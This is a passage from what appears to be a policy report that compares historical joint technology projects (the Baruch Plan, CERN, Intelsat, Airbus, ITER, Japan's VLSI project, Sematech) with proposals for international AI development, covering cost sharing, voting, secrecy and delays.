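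Others blame the American terms. Acheson and Lilienthal both disliked Baruch's clause barring vetoes on punishment. Acting against a great power would probably mean war, with or without a veto, so the clause added little security and gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse. The United States also tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific in July, during the negotiations. Brown describes American opinion as ranging from people who wanted to preserve the country's military advantage at all costs to people who thought international control was the only lasting protection. But dropping the veto clause would not have removed the Soviet objections to ownership and inspection, both central to the original report.

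The order of steps created a more basic problem. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspection before the United States disarmed, and it could not have undone that disclosure if the Americans then kept their weapons. If the United States had disarmed first, it would have had to trust that no secret Soviet programme existed. The McMahon Act weakened the American promise further by blocking the sharing of industrial atomic information until Congress was satisfied with international safeguards. This would explain why Soviet concessions on inspection in 1947 did not produce a deal. But Stalin may have wanted a bomb in any case, so a better sequence might also have failed.

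### How far the comparison with AI holds

A country that contributes researchers or data to a joint AI project could soon end up in Britain's position, because its partners keep what they have learned. European lithography machines and South Korean memory chips are more like uranium ore. AI developers need new supplies every year, which gives the suppliers leverage. A supplier would lose that leverage if it signed away its supplies for a vague promise, as Britain did in 1948.

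Secret or informal promises from a US president would also be risky for AI partners. A statute or ratified treaty would be harder to reverse, though it would need support from Congress at the start. Partners could protect themselves further by holding copies of the model weights and placing their own staff throughout the project. The rules on sharing information would matter as much as formal membership. A project that shared research papers with partners but withheld details of large training runs would repeat the Quebec Agreement's distinction between research and plants.

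The largest difference is private ownership. The US government owned the Manhattan Project's plants, so Roosevelt could offer Britain a share in something his government controlled. The McMahon Act later gave the government a monopoly over the material for bombs. Companies own today's frontier models, so a president who wanted to share them would have to negotiate, pay or use legal compulsion. The June 2026 restrictions showed that it is much easier for the government to stop a company from sharing a model than to make it share one.

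Commercial use also matters far more in AI. Nobody was selling nuclear electricity in 1943, so Churchill could give up commercial rights at little immediate cost. AI already has more than a billion users, and a country that gave up the right to use a joint model commercially would lose much of the reason to join. But American AI companies have foreign revenue to lose by cutting off a partner, which the Manhattan Project did not.

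Proposals for an international monopoly on advanced AI are a closer parallel to the Baruch Plan. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make this comparison in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and expect such proposals to face some of the same obstacles. Inspectors can look for large data centres and advanced chips, as they can for enrichment plants. But one data centre can train both harmless and dangerous models, and a thief can copy model weights far more easily than steal uranium. Rendall et al. also expect better algorithms to make very advanced AI possible on widely available hardware in the long run. An authority that owned the largest data centres would then control less of the danger over time.

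Britain and the United States also wanted to defeat a common enemy and build a specific weapon, and their cooperation weakened once they had done both. A project to keep up with frontier AI has no such end point, so its members might need each other for longer. But if AI systems took over most of the research, smaller partners would lose much of the bargaining power they had gained by contributing researchers.

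## What do CERN, Intelsat, Airbus and ITER show about sharing cost and control?

CERN, Intelsat and ITER had treaties that fixed what each member paid, how it voted and what it received. Airbus had agreements between governments and a contract between manufacturers. Britain, by contrast, had joined the atomic bomb project on promises that neither Congress nor a later president had to keep. The four later projects, which supporters of joint AI development often cite as models, divided money, votes and work in very different ways, and ITER is nearly two decades late.

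### CERN, a laboratory with little to fight over

Twelve European countries founded CERN in 1954 because particle accelerators had become too expensive for any of them to build alone. CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) limits the laboratory to "pure scientific and fundamental" research, rules out military work and requires it to make its results public.

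CERN's members pay in proportion to their average national income over the latest three years with available figures. In 2026, according to CERN, Austria owes 2.1% of the total (26.1 million Swiss francs) and Estonia owes 0.17% (2.1 million), which implies total contributions of about 1.23 billion francs. The AI institute that CFG wants would cost eight or nine times as much each year.

Each CERN member state has one vote in the Council, so Estonia's vote counts as much as Germany's, although Germany pays roughly a hundred times more. Budgets need a two-thirds majority, and the large payers have some extra protection in committee. According to CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010), the Finance Committee could recommend the scale of contributions only if two-thirds of the members supported it and those members together provided at least 51% of the money. The Council then made the final decision.

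CERN's members can also decline to join some programmes. CERN added this option in 1971, after a dispute over a large new accelerator planned for a separate site. Several countries wanted to host it, and Britain refused in 1968 to take part. CERN eventually built the accelerator next to its existing laboratory, which was cheaper, and Britain joined.

CERN's first accelerator started in 1957, and its second was briefly the most powerful in the world. In 2012 its physicists discovered the Higgs boson, the last missing particle in the standard theory of matter. Membership has roughly doubled since 1954. Only Yugoslavia and Spain have left, and Spain later rejoined. The United States tried to build an even larger accelerator, mostly with its own money, but cancelled it in 1993 after spending about $2 billion. Congress could end that project on its own, a power that no single CERN member had over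 the European one.

CERN's members have had little reason to cheat or exclude one another, because the laboratory makes almost nothing that a company could sell or an army could use. Frontier AI models have both commercial and military uses, so CERN's rules would suit the open science that EFAI promises better than the security-sensitive research that CFG wants.

### Intelsat, a commercial network under American leadership

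In the early 1960s the United States was ahead in communications satellites but behind the Soviet Union in the wider space race. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, explains why the United States decided to share its lead. A worldwide satellite network would give it a quick victory and spread American influence in developing countries. It would also forestall AT&T, which carried almost all international calls from the United States and planned a private system that would mainly have served rich countries.

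The US Congress provided for a private company, Comsat, to build the satellite network with other countries. Comsat was created in February 1963, and Intelsat, the international body that owned the satellites from August 1964, had eleven original members (COMSAT, 1978).

Intelsat's members began with an interim agreement, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member's share of the cost was also its share of the satellites and of the votes. Negotiators set the shares from forecasts of international and long-distance domestic telephone traffic. Including domestic calls raised the American share because of places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The annex gives Comsat, the American member, 61% of the votes, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Forethought gives Comsat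 60.1%, which is probably a slip. Later members could take up to 17% of the votes, which would have left Comsat with a majority of 50.6% if it started at 61%, but just under half if it started at 60.1%.

Comsat could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. Fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, needed at least 12.5 percentage points on top of Comsat's own votes. The western European countries held 30.5 points, and Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5, so a united Europe could block these decisions. For decisions needed to get the first satellites working, however, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days. Europe could then delay the network but not stop it, as long as the United States had the support of all three of Canada, Australia and Japan. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

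The interim agreement also limited what members might have to pay. It assumed a total cost of $200 million, and members had to hold a special conference before costs could go above $300 million. No member had to pay more than its part of the original estimate, but one that declined to pay more would lose some of its share to those that did. Comsat managed the work and bought from whichever company offered the best equipment at the best price. It had to spread contracts among members only when bids were about equally good. Members could use the resulting inventions without charge, but only for Intelsat's system, and rocket technology was excluded.

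Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. This was fast, but the agreement had aimed for basic global coverage by late 1967, and Comsat had ordered the first satellite before Intelsat existed.

European governments accepted American control in 1964 partly because the United States promised to renegotiate. Talks began in February 1969, and the members agreed on new terms in May 1971. These capped the American vote at 40%, transferred management from Comsat to Intelsat's own staff by 1979, and made it easier to set up regional satellite systems. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* records that the terms took effect on 12 February 1973, once two-thirds of the members, holding at least two-thirds of the shares, had approved them.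 The Americans held more than half of the shares and could have blocked the new terms, so they gave up control voluntarily. But they also had a practical reason to keep the other members in, because an international call needs a ground station at each end.

The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat. Any member of the UN's telecommunications agency could apply, but votes depended on international traffic, and most long-range Soviet communications were domestic. The United States had also kept the negotiations out of the UN, partly because it feared Soviet delays. A Soviet alternative, Intersputnik, began in 1971 and remained small.

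Intelsat had almost no competition for over a decade, but then domestic satellites, regional systems and finally fibre-optic cables took much of its business. Its rules required equal prices everywhere, so competition in rich countries forced it to cut prices in poor ones too. The end of the Cold War removed the main political reason for American support, and the members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

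### Airbus, a company built from national work shares

In the 1960s no European aircraft manufacturer was large enough to compete with Boeing. France, West Germany and Britain agreed in 1967 to plan an airliner together, but Britain withdrew in 1969 because it doubted that the aircraft would sell. The British company Hawker Siddeley stayed on as supplier of the wings. French and German manufacturers set up Airbus Industrie in 1970 as equal partners, and Spain's CASA joined a year later with a 4.2% stake. Britain returned in 1979, when British Aerospace bought 20%.

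Airbus Industrie sold the aircraft, but the partners designed and built them. France made the cockpit and assembled the aircraft in Toulouse, Germany made most of the fuselage, Britain made the wings and Spain made the tailplane. The partners' votes reflected their ownership shares, but in practice launching a new aircraft needed the consent of every large partner, because each had to finance and build its own section.

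Governments paid for much of Airbus's early development with loans that the manufacturers repaid from sales. If an aircraft sold badly, the manufacturers did not have to repay the full loan, so taxpayers carried part of the risk. The United States objected for decades. A 1992 agreement with the European Community limited direct support to a third of development costs, and in 2011 the World Trade Organization ruled that some of the loans were unlawful subsidies. It later authorised American tariffs on up to $7.5 billion of European goods a year, and European tariffs on up to $4 billion of American goods because of subsidies to Boeing.

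Governments that backed Airbus in 1970 waited over thirty years for it to lead the market. The first Airbus flew in 1972 and carried passengers from 1974, but it sold slowly. The company became a serious competitor with the A320, which entered service in 1988. Airbus first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, by 305 to 281. In 2024 it delivered 766 to Boeing's 348, though Boeing's safety and production problems explain much of that gap.

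Dividing the work by country was expensive. Airbus had to fly or ship large sections across Europe for assembly. The partners also had a conflict of interest, because each was an owner of Airbus and a supplier to it. A partner gained from charging a high price for its own section and had little reason to reveal what the section cost. To solve this, the partners merged their Airbus operations into one company in 2001.

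The national divisions continued after the merger. Engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse used different versions of the same design software for the A380 airliner. When workers in Toulouse tried to join the sections, the electrical cables did not fit. The problem delayed deliveries by nearly two years, and in 2006 the parent company expected it to reduce profits by €4.8 billion over the following years.

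### ITER, a reactor made of donated parts

ITER is an experimental reactor in southern France meant to show that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, could produce useful energy. Its members are China, the EU, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They signed the ITER treaty in November 2006, and its text accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006).

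Europe pays 45.6% of ITER's construction cost and the other members pay 9.1% each, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Members contribute mostly in kind, meaning each pays its own companies to make parts and sends them to France. All members have equal rights to the resulting technology. This arrangement lets every member learn how to build a fusion reactor while spending most of its money at home.

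The ITER treaty requires unanimity for setting the total budget, changing how costs are shared, choosing the director-general and admitting new members. On other matters, if members cannot reach consensus, they vote in proportion to their contributions. Members other than the EU, which hosts the project, could leave after ten years, but a member that leaves still owes its full share of construction costs.

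Politics influenced the division of work on ITER from the beginning. Japan had wanted to host the reactor. In return for Japan accepting the French site, Europe promised to support a Japanese director-general and to let Japanese suppliers make some of the parts that Europe was paying for. The European Commission valued that work at about 10% of construction costs, roughly equal to Japan's own contribution, so Japanese industry received about twice as much work as Japan paid for.

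When ITER's members signed the treaty, they expected to switch on the reactor in about 2016. They later moved the date to 2020 and then, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, to December 2025. In 2024 ITER's managers dropped that first test, which Director-General Pietro Barabaschi called "really rather symbolic" in Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. They now plan to start with a more complete machine in 2034. Experiments with the fuel a power plant would use will not begin until 2039, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

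Europe's construction budget for ITER was €6.6 billion in 2010. Research Professional News' *Auditors warn of Iter cost increase* (2014) reported that auditors considered the schedule unrealistic and saw a significant risk that the cost would rise. The estimate then rose 82% to €12 billion in constant prices, according to Agence Europe's *ITER nuclear fusion project could suffer further delays and cost overruns*. By the end of 2024 Europe expected to spend €25.8 billion in total, though inflation accounts for part of that increase.

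Nobody has a reliable figure for ITER's total cost to its seven members. Gizmodo cites an estimate of over $22 billion, four times the original cost, but Europe alone now expects to pay more than that. Such confusion is likely when members contribute in kind. Each member agreed to deliver certain parts and pays whatever these cost in its own country, so the project has no common bill.

ITER blames the delays on the pandemic, the difficulty of making parts that nobody had made before, and defects in sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the reaction. Europe and South Korea each make some of the vessel's nine sections, which must fit together very precisely. ITER's director-general is responsible for the quality of the finished machine but does not employ or pay the manufacturers.

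Work on ITER has gone better since the 2024 revision. The project was slightly ahead of its new schedule and under budget in 2024 and 2025, according to ITER (2025). World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that workers had installed the sixth vessel section almost six months early. These results show better management, but against a schedule that ITER had just extended by about nine years.

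ITER's new schedule runs longer than its treaty allows. The European Court of Auditors reports that the project would now end in 2059 instead of 2042, but members can extend the treaty's original 35 years by no more than ten, to 2052. To finish, they would have to amend the treaty, and all seven would have to ratify the amendment, so one dissatisfied member could demand concessions from the rest.

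### The four arrangements side by side

The table gives the original terms for Intelsat and the terms before the 2001 merger for Airbus.

| | CERN | Intelsat | Airbus | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Basic physics | Global telephone and television links | Airliners to compete with American ones | Proof that fusion power can work |
| Who pays | Members, by national income | Members, by expected use | Manufacturers, with state loans | Europe 45.6%, six others 9.1% each |
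| Votes | One per country | By share, with 61% for Comsat | By ownership share | Unanimity on major decisions, otherwise by contribution |
| Who does the work | Mostly one laboratory | The best bidder | Each country makes its own sections | Each member makes its own parts |
| What members receive | Published results | Service, income and limited use of inventions | Work and profits | Work and equal rights to the technology |
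| Agreement to first working product | 3 years | 8 months | 5 years | 28 years expected |
| Later history | Two members left, one returned | Less US control from 1973, private from 2001 | Single company from 2001 | All seven members remain |

### Speed, fair returns and lasting membership

Intelsat, the fastest of the projects, had one manager that could choose its suppliers, and CERN had a director who controlled the staff and the site. ITER's managers have much less control over the people making its parts, and their own explanation of the delays suggests that this contributed to them.

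Airbus also divided work by country, but it produced an aircraft within five years. Its partners kept the same specialities from one aircraft to the next, so the British became very good at wings. The partners also lost sales if they were late. ITER's members are building most parts for the first time and have no customers waiting. National work shares are probably less harmful when partners can practise and when delay costs them money.

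Europe's rocket programmes are a better test of management than these four projects. In the 1960s several European countries tried to build Europa, a rocket with a British first stage, a French second stage and a German third stage. Every attempt to reach orbit failed, and the governments cancelled it in 1973. Many of the same countries then built Ariane and again divided the work among their industries, but this time the French space agency was in charge and France paid most of the cost. Ariane reached orbit on its first launch in 1979. Putting one organisation in charge appears to have helped even with the work still divided, but the engineers had also learned from Europa's failures.

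A joint AI project could avoid some of ITER's difficulties, because computing time is easier to share than reactor parts. If Poland delivered fewer GPU-hours than promised to EFAI, another member could replace them. Splitting the research would be riskier. If one country prepared the data, another designed the model and a third wrote the training software, a fault in one part could waste the whole training run, much as wiring problems delayed the A380.

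What counted as a fair return also differed between the projects. CERN gives everyone the results, Intelsat paid members according to their investment, and Airbus and ITER guaranteed work to national industries. Guaranteed work helps governments defend the expense to voters, but it means the project can't always choose the best supplier. Intelsat's rule avoided that restriction, but American companies were ahead in the technology and won most of the early contracts. European governments resented this, which was one reason they wanted new terms. A joint AI project that always hired the best company would have the same problem if that company was usually American.

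Strict exit rules do not seem necessary for lasting membership. CERN's members can leave fairly easily, yet almost all stay, probably because the cost is modest and none could afford a comparable laboratory alone. No member has left ITER since its treaty took effect, but this is harder to interpret because construction is the main expense and leaving would save little money. The United States left during an earlier design phase in 1999 and rejoined the project in 2003.

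ITER kept Russia as a member after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and representatives of all seven members attended its council more than four years later, in June 2026, according to ITER (2026). Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes the EU's dilemma over its continued reliance on Russian expertise and technology. CERN, where Russia was never a full member, ended its cooperation agreement with the country in November 2024. A partnership is thus more durable when its members contribute unique parts, but a member that becomes hostile is also harder to remove, and in an AI project it might already have the model weights.

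### Why four cases cannot establish a rule

ITER is the slowest of the four projects. It is also the only one that requires unanimity on its total budget, includes geopolitical rivals and depends on a technology that nobody had shown to work at the necessary scale. Any of these differences could explain the delay, and four cases are too few to tell which ones do. The technology alone might explain much of it, since a fusion reactor run by one country could also have been late.

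Later authors also chose these cases because they were famous, and most famous projects either succeeded or survived. Few people propose modelling an AI project on Europa, the failed European rocket. Airbus had national work shares and state loans, but so did Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built together in the same period, and only two airlines bought it. Airbus's success therefore doesn't show that these arrangements create a world-class company. A fair test would start with all large joint technology projects, including those that governments abandoned during negotiations.

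The individual histories are more useful than any pattern across them. The A380's cables and ITER's faulty vessel sections show how dividing work among partners can cause delay, whatever the average effect. Intelsat's voting rules show that allies will sometimes accept a minority of the votes if they can block certain decisions and expect better terms later.

### Is Intelsat the closest precedent for AI?

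Hadshar and MacAskill think Intelsat has more in common with a project to build AGI than the usual comparisons, the Manhattan Project and CERN. They expect AGI to have mainly commercial uses, whereas the Manhattan Project made a weapon and CERN does pure science. Satellites were commercial too, and they also mattered to governments. Hadshar and MacAskill think Intelsat shows that countries can jointly build such a technology and that a leading country can gain from sharing it. They do not claim that a joint AGI project would be desirable, or that Intelsat is clearly a better model than CERN.

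Under a proposal for an "Intelsat for AGI", which draws on Intelsat's history, a joint project would start with a few allies, because large negotiations are slow. Members would sign interim terms first and leave the hardest disputes for later. Weighted votes would let the United States keep primary control, while special majorities would give its allies some influence. A joint project could also change which technology is adopted. AT&T preferred satellites that would have moved across the sky and needed expensive ground stations. Intelsat instead adopted the type the US government wanted, which stayed above one point on the equator and which poorer countries could use more cheaply.

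One objection to the Intelsat comparison is that satellite technology was already largely known. Before the 1964 agreement, the United States had launched a communications satellite, in 1958, and had tested one in the type of orbit Intelsat would use. Intelsat mainly had to buy and operate satellites, so its members could estimate the cost and write a ceiling into the agreement. An AGI project would have to discover how to build its product, and its budget would be much harder to fix. At the Oxford memo's estimate of 2.4-fold growth a year, the cost of a leading training run rises by half in under six months, the same margin that triggered Intelsat's special conference. If members could decline to pay more, as in Intelsat, the richest members would soon own a larger share of the project.

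Everyone in 1964 expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States could agree to give up some control later in exchange for a faster start. Unlike satellites, an AI system could help to design its successors, so the leader's advantage might grow and leave it with less reason to accept weaker terms in a renegotiation. Hadshar and MacAskill acknowledge this possibility. The 1964 Intelsat agreement makes it more worrying, because the interim terms stayed in force until the members replaced them, which took three years longer than planned. The delay did little harm with telephone satellites, but after a similar delay in an AGI project, allies could no longer have anything the leader needed.

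The United States also needed other countries in order to use its satellites, but it can use an AI model without any foreign partner. Hadshar and MacAskill reply that the country still depends on allies for chips, since the most advanced ones require Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. This dependence gives some allies more bargaining power than they had over satellites. It does little for a country such as Spain or Canada, which could supply researchers and money but not an irreplaceable part.

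Another difference is that the US government acted before AT&T had built its network, whereas AI companies already have products, customers and most of the necessary chips. A government that wanted an AI version of Comsat would have to buy their cooperation, compel it or compete with them. Hadshar and MacAskill agree that this makes a joint project harder, but they expect governments to become more involved as AI grows more expensive and more important to defence.

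Military use is the hardest problem for the comparison. Armed forces built separate satellites for their secret communications, so Intelsat could leave most military matters aside. But the same general-purpose AI model can write advertisements and plan cyberattacks. Hadshar and MacAskill suggest admitting only very close allies, such as the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), or giving full access to a few founders and less to everyone else. But a Five Eyes project would leave out Taiwan and the Netherlands, the allies whose chip industries are supposed to make an agreement worthwhile for the United States.

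## What did joint research by rival chip companies achieve?

Competing chipmakers pooled research in Japan's VLSI project from 1976 to 1980 and in the American consortium Sematech from 1987. Both projects developed useful manufacturing technology, and Sematech's members kept funding the consortium after the government stopped. But the companies kept much of their most valuable work to themselves, and economists still cannot say how much either project contributed to its country's success.

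### Japan's VLSI project

In 1975 there were rumours in Japan that IBM was planning a new generation of computers built on very large scale integration (VLSI) chips, which each hold a very large number of transistors. *From Imitation to Innovation* (Sakakibara, 1983) describes how the governing party responded by proposing a joint laboratory. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba disliked the idea but wanted the government money that came with it.

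The project cost about ¥70 billion ($288 million) over four years, including ¥30 billion in interest-free government loans. About 100 researchers, most on loan from the five companies, worked in a shared laboratory on basic problems such as drawing finer circuits and making better silicon crystals. The companies split into two groups for work closer to products, with Fujitsu, Hitachi and Mitsubishi in one and NEC and Toshiba in the other. The groups' laboratories were scattered across company sites and exchanged little information.

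The companies took about a year to choose research topics for the common laboratory and half a year to agree on its location, a wing of an NEC laboratory. Managers mixed people from different companies in each team but let every company evaluate its own staff. The managing director, Masato Nebashi, also went drinking with the researchers as often as he could, which some people called "management by whisky".

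By 1980 the project had built three kinds of electron-beam machine that could draw lines no wider than one micrometre. Its members had applied for more than 1,000 patents, but only 16% of the applications named inventors from different companies. The manager of the common laboratory said that Japan had caught up with IBM. Foreign suppliers' share of the Japanese market for chipmaking equipment fell from 70–80% to about 50%.

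Sakakibara relied heavily on information from participants and could not know what the companies would have achieved separately. Ham, Linden and Appleyard (1998) point out in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* that Japan's state telephone company also ran chip projects in the same years. The VLSI project therefore deserves only part of the credit for Japan's progress.

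### How it alarmed American producers

In February 1978 *Fortune* ran an article about Japanese spies in Silicon Valley, and Congress held hearings on innovation that year and the next. In a study for Congress, Gresser (1980) recalled that a trade war had seemed imminent. American chipmakers complained that the VLSI project was an unfair trade barrier because they could not use its patents. In January 1980 Japan's industry ministry promised to license the patents to them.

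The project's budget was too small to explain this alarm. It averaged $72 million a year, and the head of Texas Instruments said his company could and did spend that much alone. The project also spent between a quarter and a third of its money on American equipment. But Japanese companies were gaining on their American competitors, and in 1985 Japan became the world's largest chip producer. The Americans were right that their lead was disappearing, although they had little evidence that joint research was the main cause.

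SHMJ, Japan's semiconductor history museum, links Japan's VLSI project to the 1984 US law that made joint research easier. In 1987, a Pentagon advisory board warned that the decline of American chipmaking could threaten national security. Flamm and Wang (2003) conclude in *SEMATECH Revisited* that the Japanese project also partly inspired Sematech's cooperative structure.

### Sematech's turn to equipment suppliers

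Sematech had 14 founding members, including IBM, Intel, AT&T, Motorola and Texas Instruments. They had about 80% of American chipmaking capacity, according to *Federal Research* (1992) by GAO, the congressional audit agency. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year. The Defense Department added up to $100 million a year, about half the budget. Members also supplied more than half of the 400 technical staff at the laboratory in Austin, Texas. Only American-owned companies could join. In 1988 Sematech rejected a Japanese company with American operations. Flamm and Wang identify the company as NEC, but Irwin and Klenow identify it as Hitachi in *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996).

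The founders planned to spend over 80% of the budget inside Sematech, mostly on developing production methods in a model factory. In 1989 they gave priority to American equipment suppliers instead. Spending on projects with equipment makers rose from less than $30 million that year to about $130 million in 1991.

To explain this change, GAO emphasises an internal study which found that members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers, a share low enough to threaten those suppliers' survival. Ham and colleagues say the main reason was members' reluctance to share the production methods that helped them compete. The two explanations are compatible. Webre (1990) noted in *Using R&D Consortia for Commercial Innovation* that rivals can agree on research that affects competition among their suppliers rather than among themselves.

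Some of the secrecy turned out to be unnecessary. When members discussed their manufacturing problems, they often found that they had been protecting similar trade secrets and struggling with the same faults. But no company could have found this out without risking the loss of a secret that really was unique. Suppliers had similar fears, so most equipment projects moved to the suppliers' sites, and the suppliers generally kept the rights to the results.

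Sematech also lost some members over its new direction. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993, complaining that Sematech was giving grants to equipment companies when it should have been developing better ways to make chips. Sematech's original aim was for the United States to regain world leadership in chip manufacturing by the end of 1992. GAO expected the United States only to match Japan in equipment, with Japanese factories still producing a higher share of working chips.

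### Less duplication or less effort?

Irwin and Klenow tested how Sematech affected its members' research spending. They used financial data from 1970 to 1993 on 71 American companies, six of which were Sematech members. They left out IBM, AT&T and other members whose main business was not chips.

Before 1988, members spent an average of 10.5% of sales on research and non-members 7.4%. From 1988, the averages were 11.4% and 11.3%. The gap may have narrowed only because new companies did more research than the ones they replaced, so Irwin and Klenow compared each company with its own record, allowing for its age, its spending in the previous year and industry-wide changes. They found that membership reduced research spending by between 1.0 and 1.8 percentage points of sales. The six members had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so a reduction of 1.4 points was worth about $300 million a year.

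Irwin and Klenow think the members saved money by avoiding duplicate work. If one laboratory tests a new machine for everyone, each company can spend less and still learn as much. Flamm and Wang object that members might instead have been making less effort, as d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model predicts when spillovers are small. The table compares both explanations with a third possibility, that Sematech committed its members to extra research with wide benefits.

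| | Less duplication | Less effort | Extra shared research | Irwin and Klenow's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members' research spending | Falls | Falls | Rises by up to 1% of sales | Fell |
| Members' profits | Rise at once | Rise | Rise after a delay | Rose |
| Members' productivity growth | Unchanged | Slows | Speeds up | Too variable to tell |

The fall in spending suggests that extra shared research was not the main effect. Members may instead have duplicated less of each other's work, or they may have coordinated a cut in research. Productivity data could have distinguished between these two explanations, but productivity varied too much from year to year. Sematech's rules make less duplication somewhat more likely, because members could do as much of their own research as they wanted and so had no formal way to enforce a cut. Only five members replied to a poll by Irwin and Klenow.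 Three reported no effect on their total spending, and two said that greater efficiency had let them spend less.

The size of the effect is also in doubt. Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data but could not reproduce many of the results. The 1996 paper had swapped the headings on two sets of estimates. With small and large companies weighted equally, the reported reduction should have been 0.01 points instead of 1.04. Giving large companies more weight still showed a reduction of about 1.5 points. Flamm and Wang also found that 12 of the 71 companies did not make or design chips. They added 46 companies and five more years of data, but their estimates were still very imprecise. They concluded that Sematech probably reduced its members' research spending "somewhat".

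The best evidence that Sematech was useful is that its members increased their payments when federal funding ended in 1996. This shows that Sematech was worth the cost to them, but not that taxpayers got good value from the earlier subsidy.

### Who deserves credit for the American recovery?

American chipmakers recovered while Sematech was operating, but Irwin and Klenow think three other changes at about the same time may explain most of the recovery. The dollar fell, which made American chips cheaper abroad. A trade agreement with Japan reduced foreign competition. Demand also shifted from memory chips, where Japanese companies led, towards microprocessors.

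The timing supports them. The industry's profits began to recover in 1988, when Sematech had barely started work. New manufacturing technology would have taken longer to raise profits. Savings from less duplication could have raised profits immediately, but only by about the amount saved. In July 1992, GAO's earlier *Federal Research* report said it was unclear how much credit Sematech deserved.

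Comparing members with non-members solves only part of this problem. It removes the effect of a weaker dollar if both groups benefited equally, but it also removes any benefit that Sematech brought to the whole industry, such as better equipment that non-members could also buy. Most of the ten non-members that GAO interviewed had gained little or nothing directly from Sematech's research, yet half of them thought it was helping the American industry to a moderate extent or more.

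Experts were slow to notice the recovery. In 1989, a year after profits began to rise, a commission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology called the industry "too fragmented" to compete with Japan and recommended consolidation. Langlois and Steinmueller (1999) rejected that diagnosis. If the government had followed the commission's recommendation, companies might have merged to solve a problem that was already shrinking.

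### Which Japanese consortia worked best

In *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, the economists Lee Branstetter and Mariko Sakakibara (a different Sakakibara from the one who studied the VLSI project) used data on about 145 consortia that the Japanese government sponsored between 1980 and 1992. They counted members' patents in each consortium's field before, during and after the project, and compared them with those of similar companies outside it. Members patented more, but by only about 5% in the strictest comparison.

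Consortia did best when they concentrated on basic research and when their members already held patents in similar fields, and so could learn more from one another. They appeared to do worse when members sold competing products, but this result was weaker and disappeared in some tests. Larger budgets made little difference, though it was hard to measure how much each company actually spent. Centralised management had no clear effect, which casts some doubt on the earlier view that the common laboratory was the main reason for the VLSI project's success. However, the evidence on management comes from surveys covering only 53 consortia.

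Ownership rules may have encouraged companies to withhold discoveries, because patents from joint work often belonged to the consortium. Members' advantage in patenting shrank as a typical project neared its end, then grew again afterwards. Branstetter and Sakakibara suspect that companies saved discoveries until they could own them, though they may also have needed time to develop what they had learned.

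In an earlier study, *Japanese Research Consortia* (1997), Branstetter and Sakakibara found that companies that often joined consortia spent more on research and were more productive at it. Irwin and Klenow found that Sematech reduced its members' research spending. Part of the difference may be that the Japanese government generally chose companies with complementary skills that were often not direct competitors. Sematech's research was also much more practical. *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium* reports that about 80% of Sematech's research money went to projects meant to produce results within one to three years.

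### The Fifth Generation project

In the early 1980s Japan began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason and understand human language. According to Sakakibara, the plan involved nine companies, about 40 scientists and roughly $40 million a year, which was little more than half of what the VLSI project spent in an average year.

Foreign governments responded on a much larger scale, partly because the VLSI project had made Japanese consortia look formidable. In 1983 the United States started its Strategic Computing programme, which spent about $1 billion over ten years, and Britain started the Alvey programme. By 1992 the Japanese researchers had built experimental computers that used many processors at once for logical reasoning. Few customers wanted them, since ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper.

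The VLSI project had a known competitor to catch, a deadline and several promising techniques to test, whereas the Fifth Generation researchers had to invent a new kind of computer. The approach they chose early on turned out to have limited commercial use. Foreign governments could see the members and ambitious goals from the start but had to wait years for results. Their own computing programmes were not necessarily wasted, because much of the research had other uses.

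### What carries over to AI laboratories

AI companies are likely to guard their training methods as chipmakers guarded their production methods. Sematech's history suggests that AI companies would find it easier to cooperate on equipment and security than on training. But Sematech's members were helping suppliers in decline, whereas AI developers' suppliers include Nvidia, one of the strongest companies in the AI industry. Google also designs its own AI chips, so it competes with other AI developers in hardware.

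Leading AI companies may also be protecting similar secrets, since their models perform similarly. They could find out by exchanging a few researchers to work on a narrow problem, which would cost less than merging whole laboratories. If the joint project owned the results, however, the companies might save their best ideas for later, as Japanese companies apparently did.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI work on very similar technology, which favours pooling research, but they compete for the same customers, which counts against it. Smaller developers in different countries or industries would compete less directly but have less frontier knowledge to share. EFAI's focus on long-term research fits the Japanese findings well, but a gain of around 5% would do little to make up for its small budget.

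A joint AI laboratory would also have to make decisions faster than the chip consortia did. The VLSI companies spent a year choosing topics, and Sematech changed direction in its second year. AI developers catch up with one another so quickly that similar delays could leave a joint laboratory working on problems its competitors had already solved.

Research budgets can be a misleading measure of whether pooling slows AI development. If AI companies spent less after forming a consortium, they might be making less effort, or they might be sharing experiments that each had previously run alone. In the second case, AI could advance just as quickly as before.

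## How does sharing development change who is ahead?

AI developers overtake one another so often that a joint project could change their order within months, or come too late to affect it. A lead is the time a follower would need to reach the leader's current capability. Nobody can observe that time in advance, so analysts estimate it from compute, test scores, or how long ago the leader reached the follower's current score.

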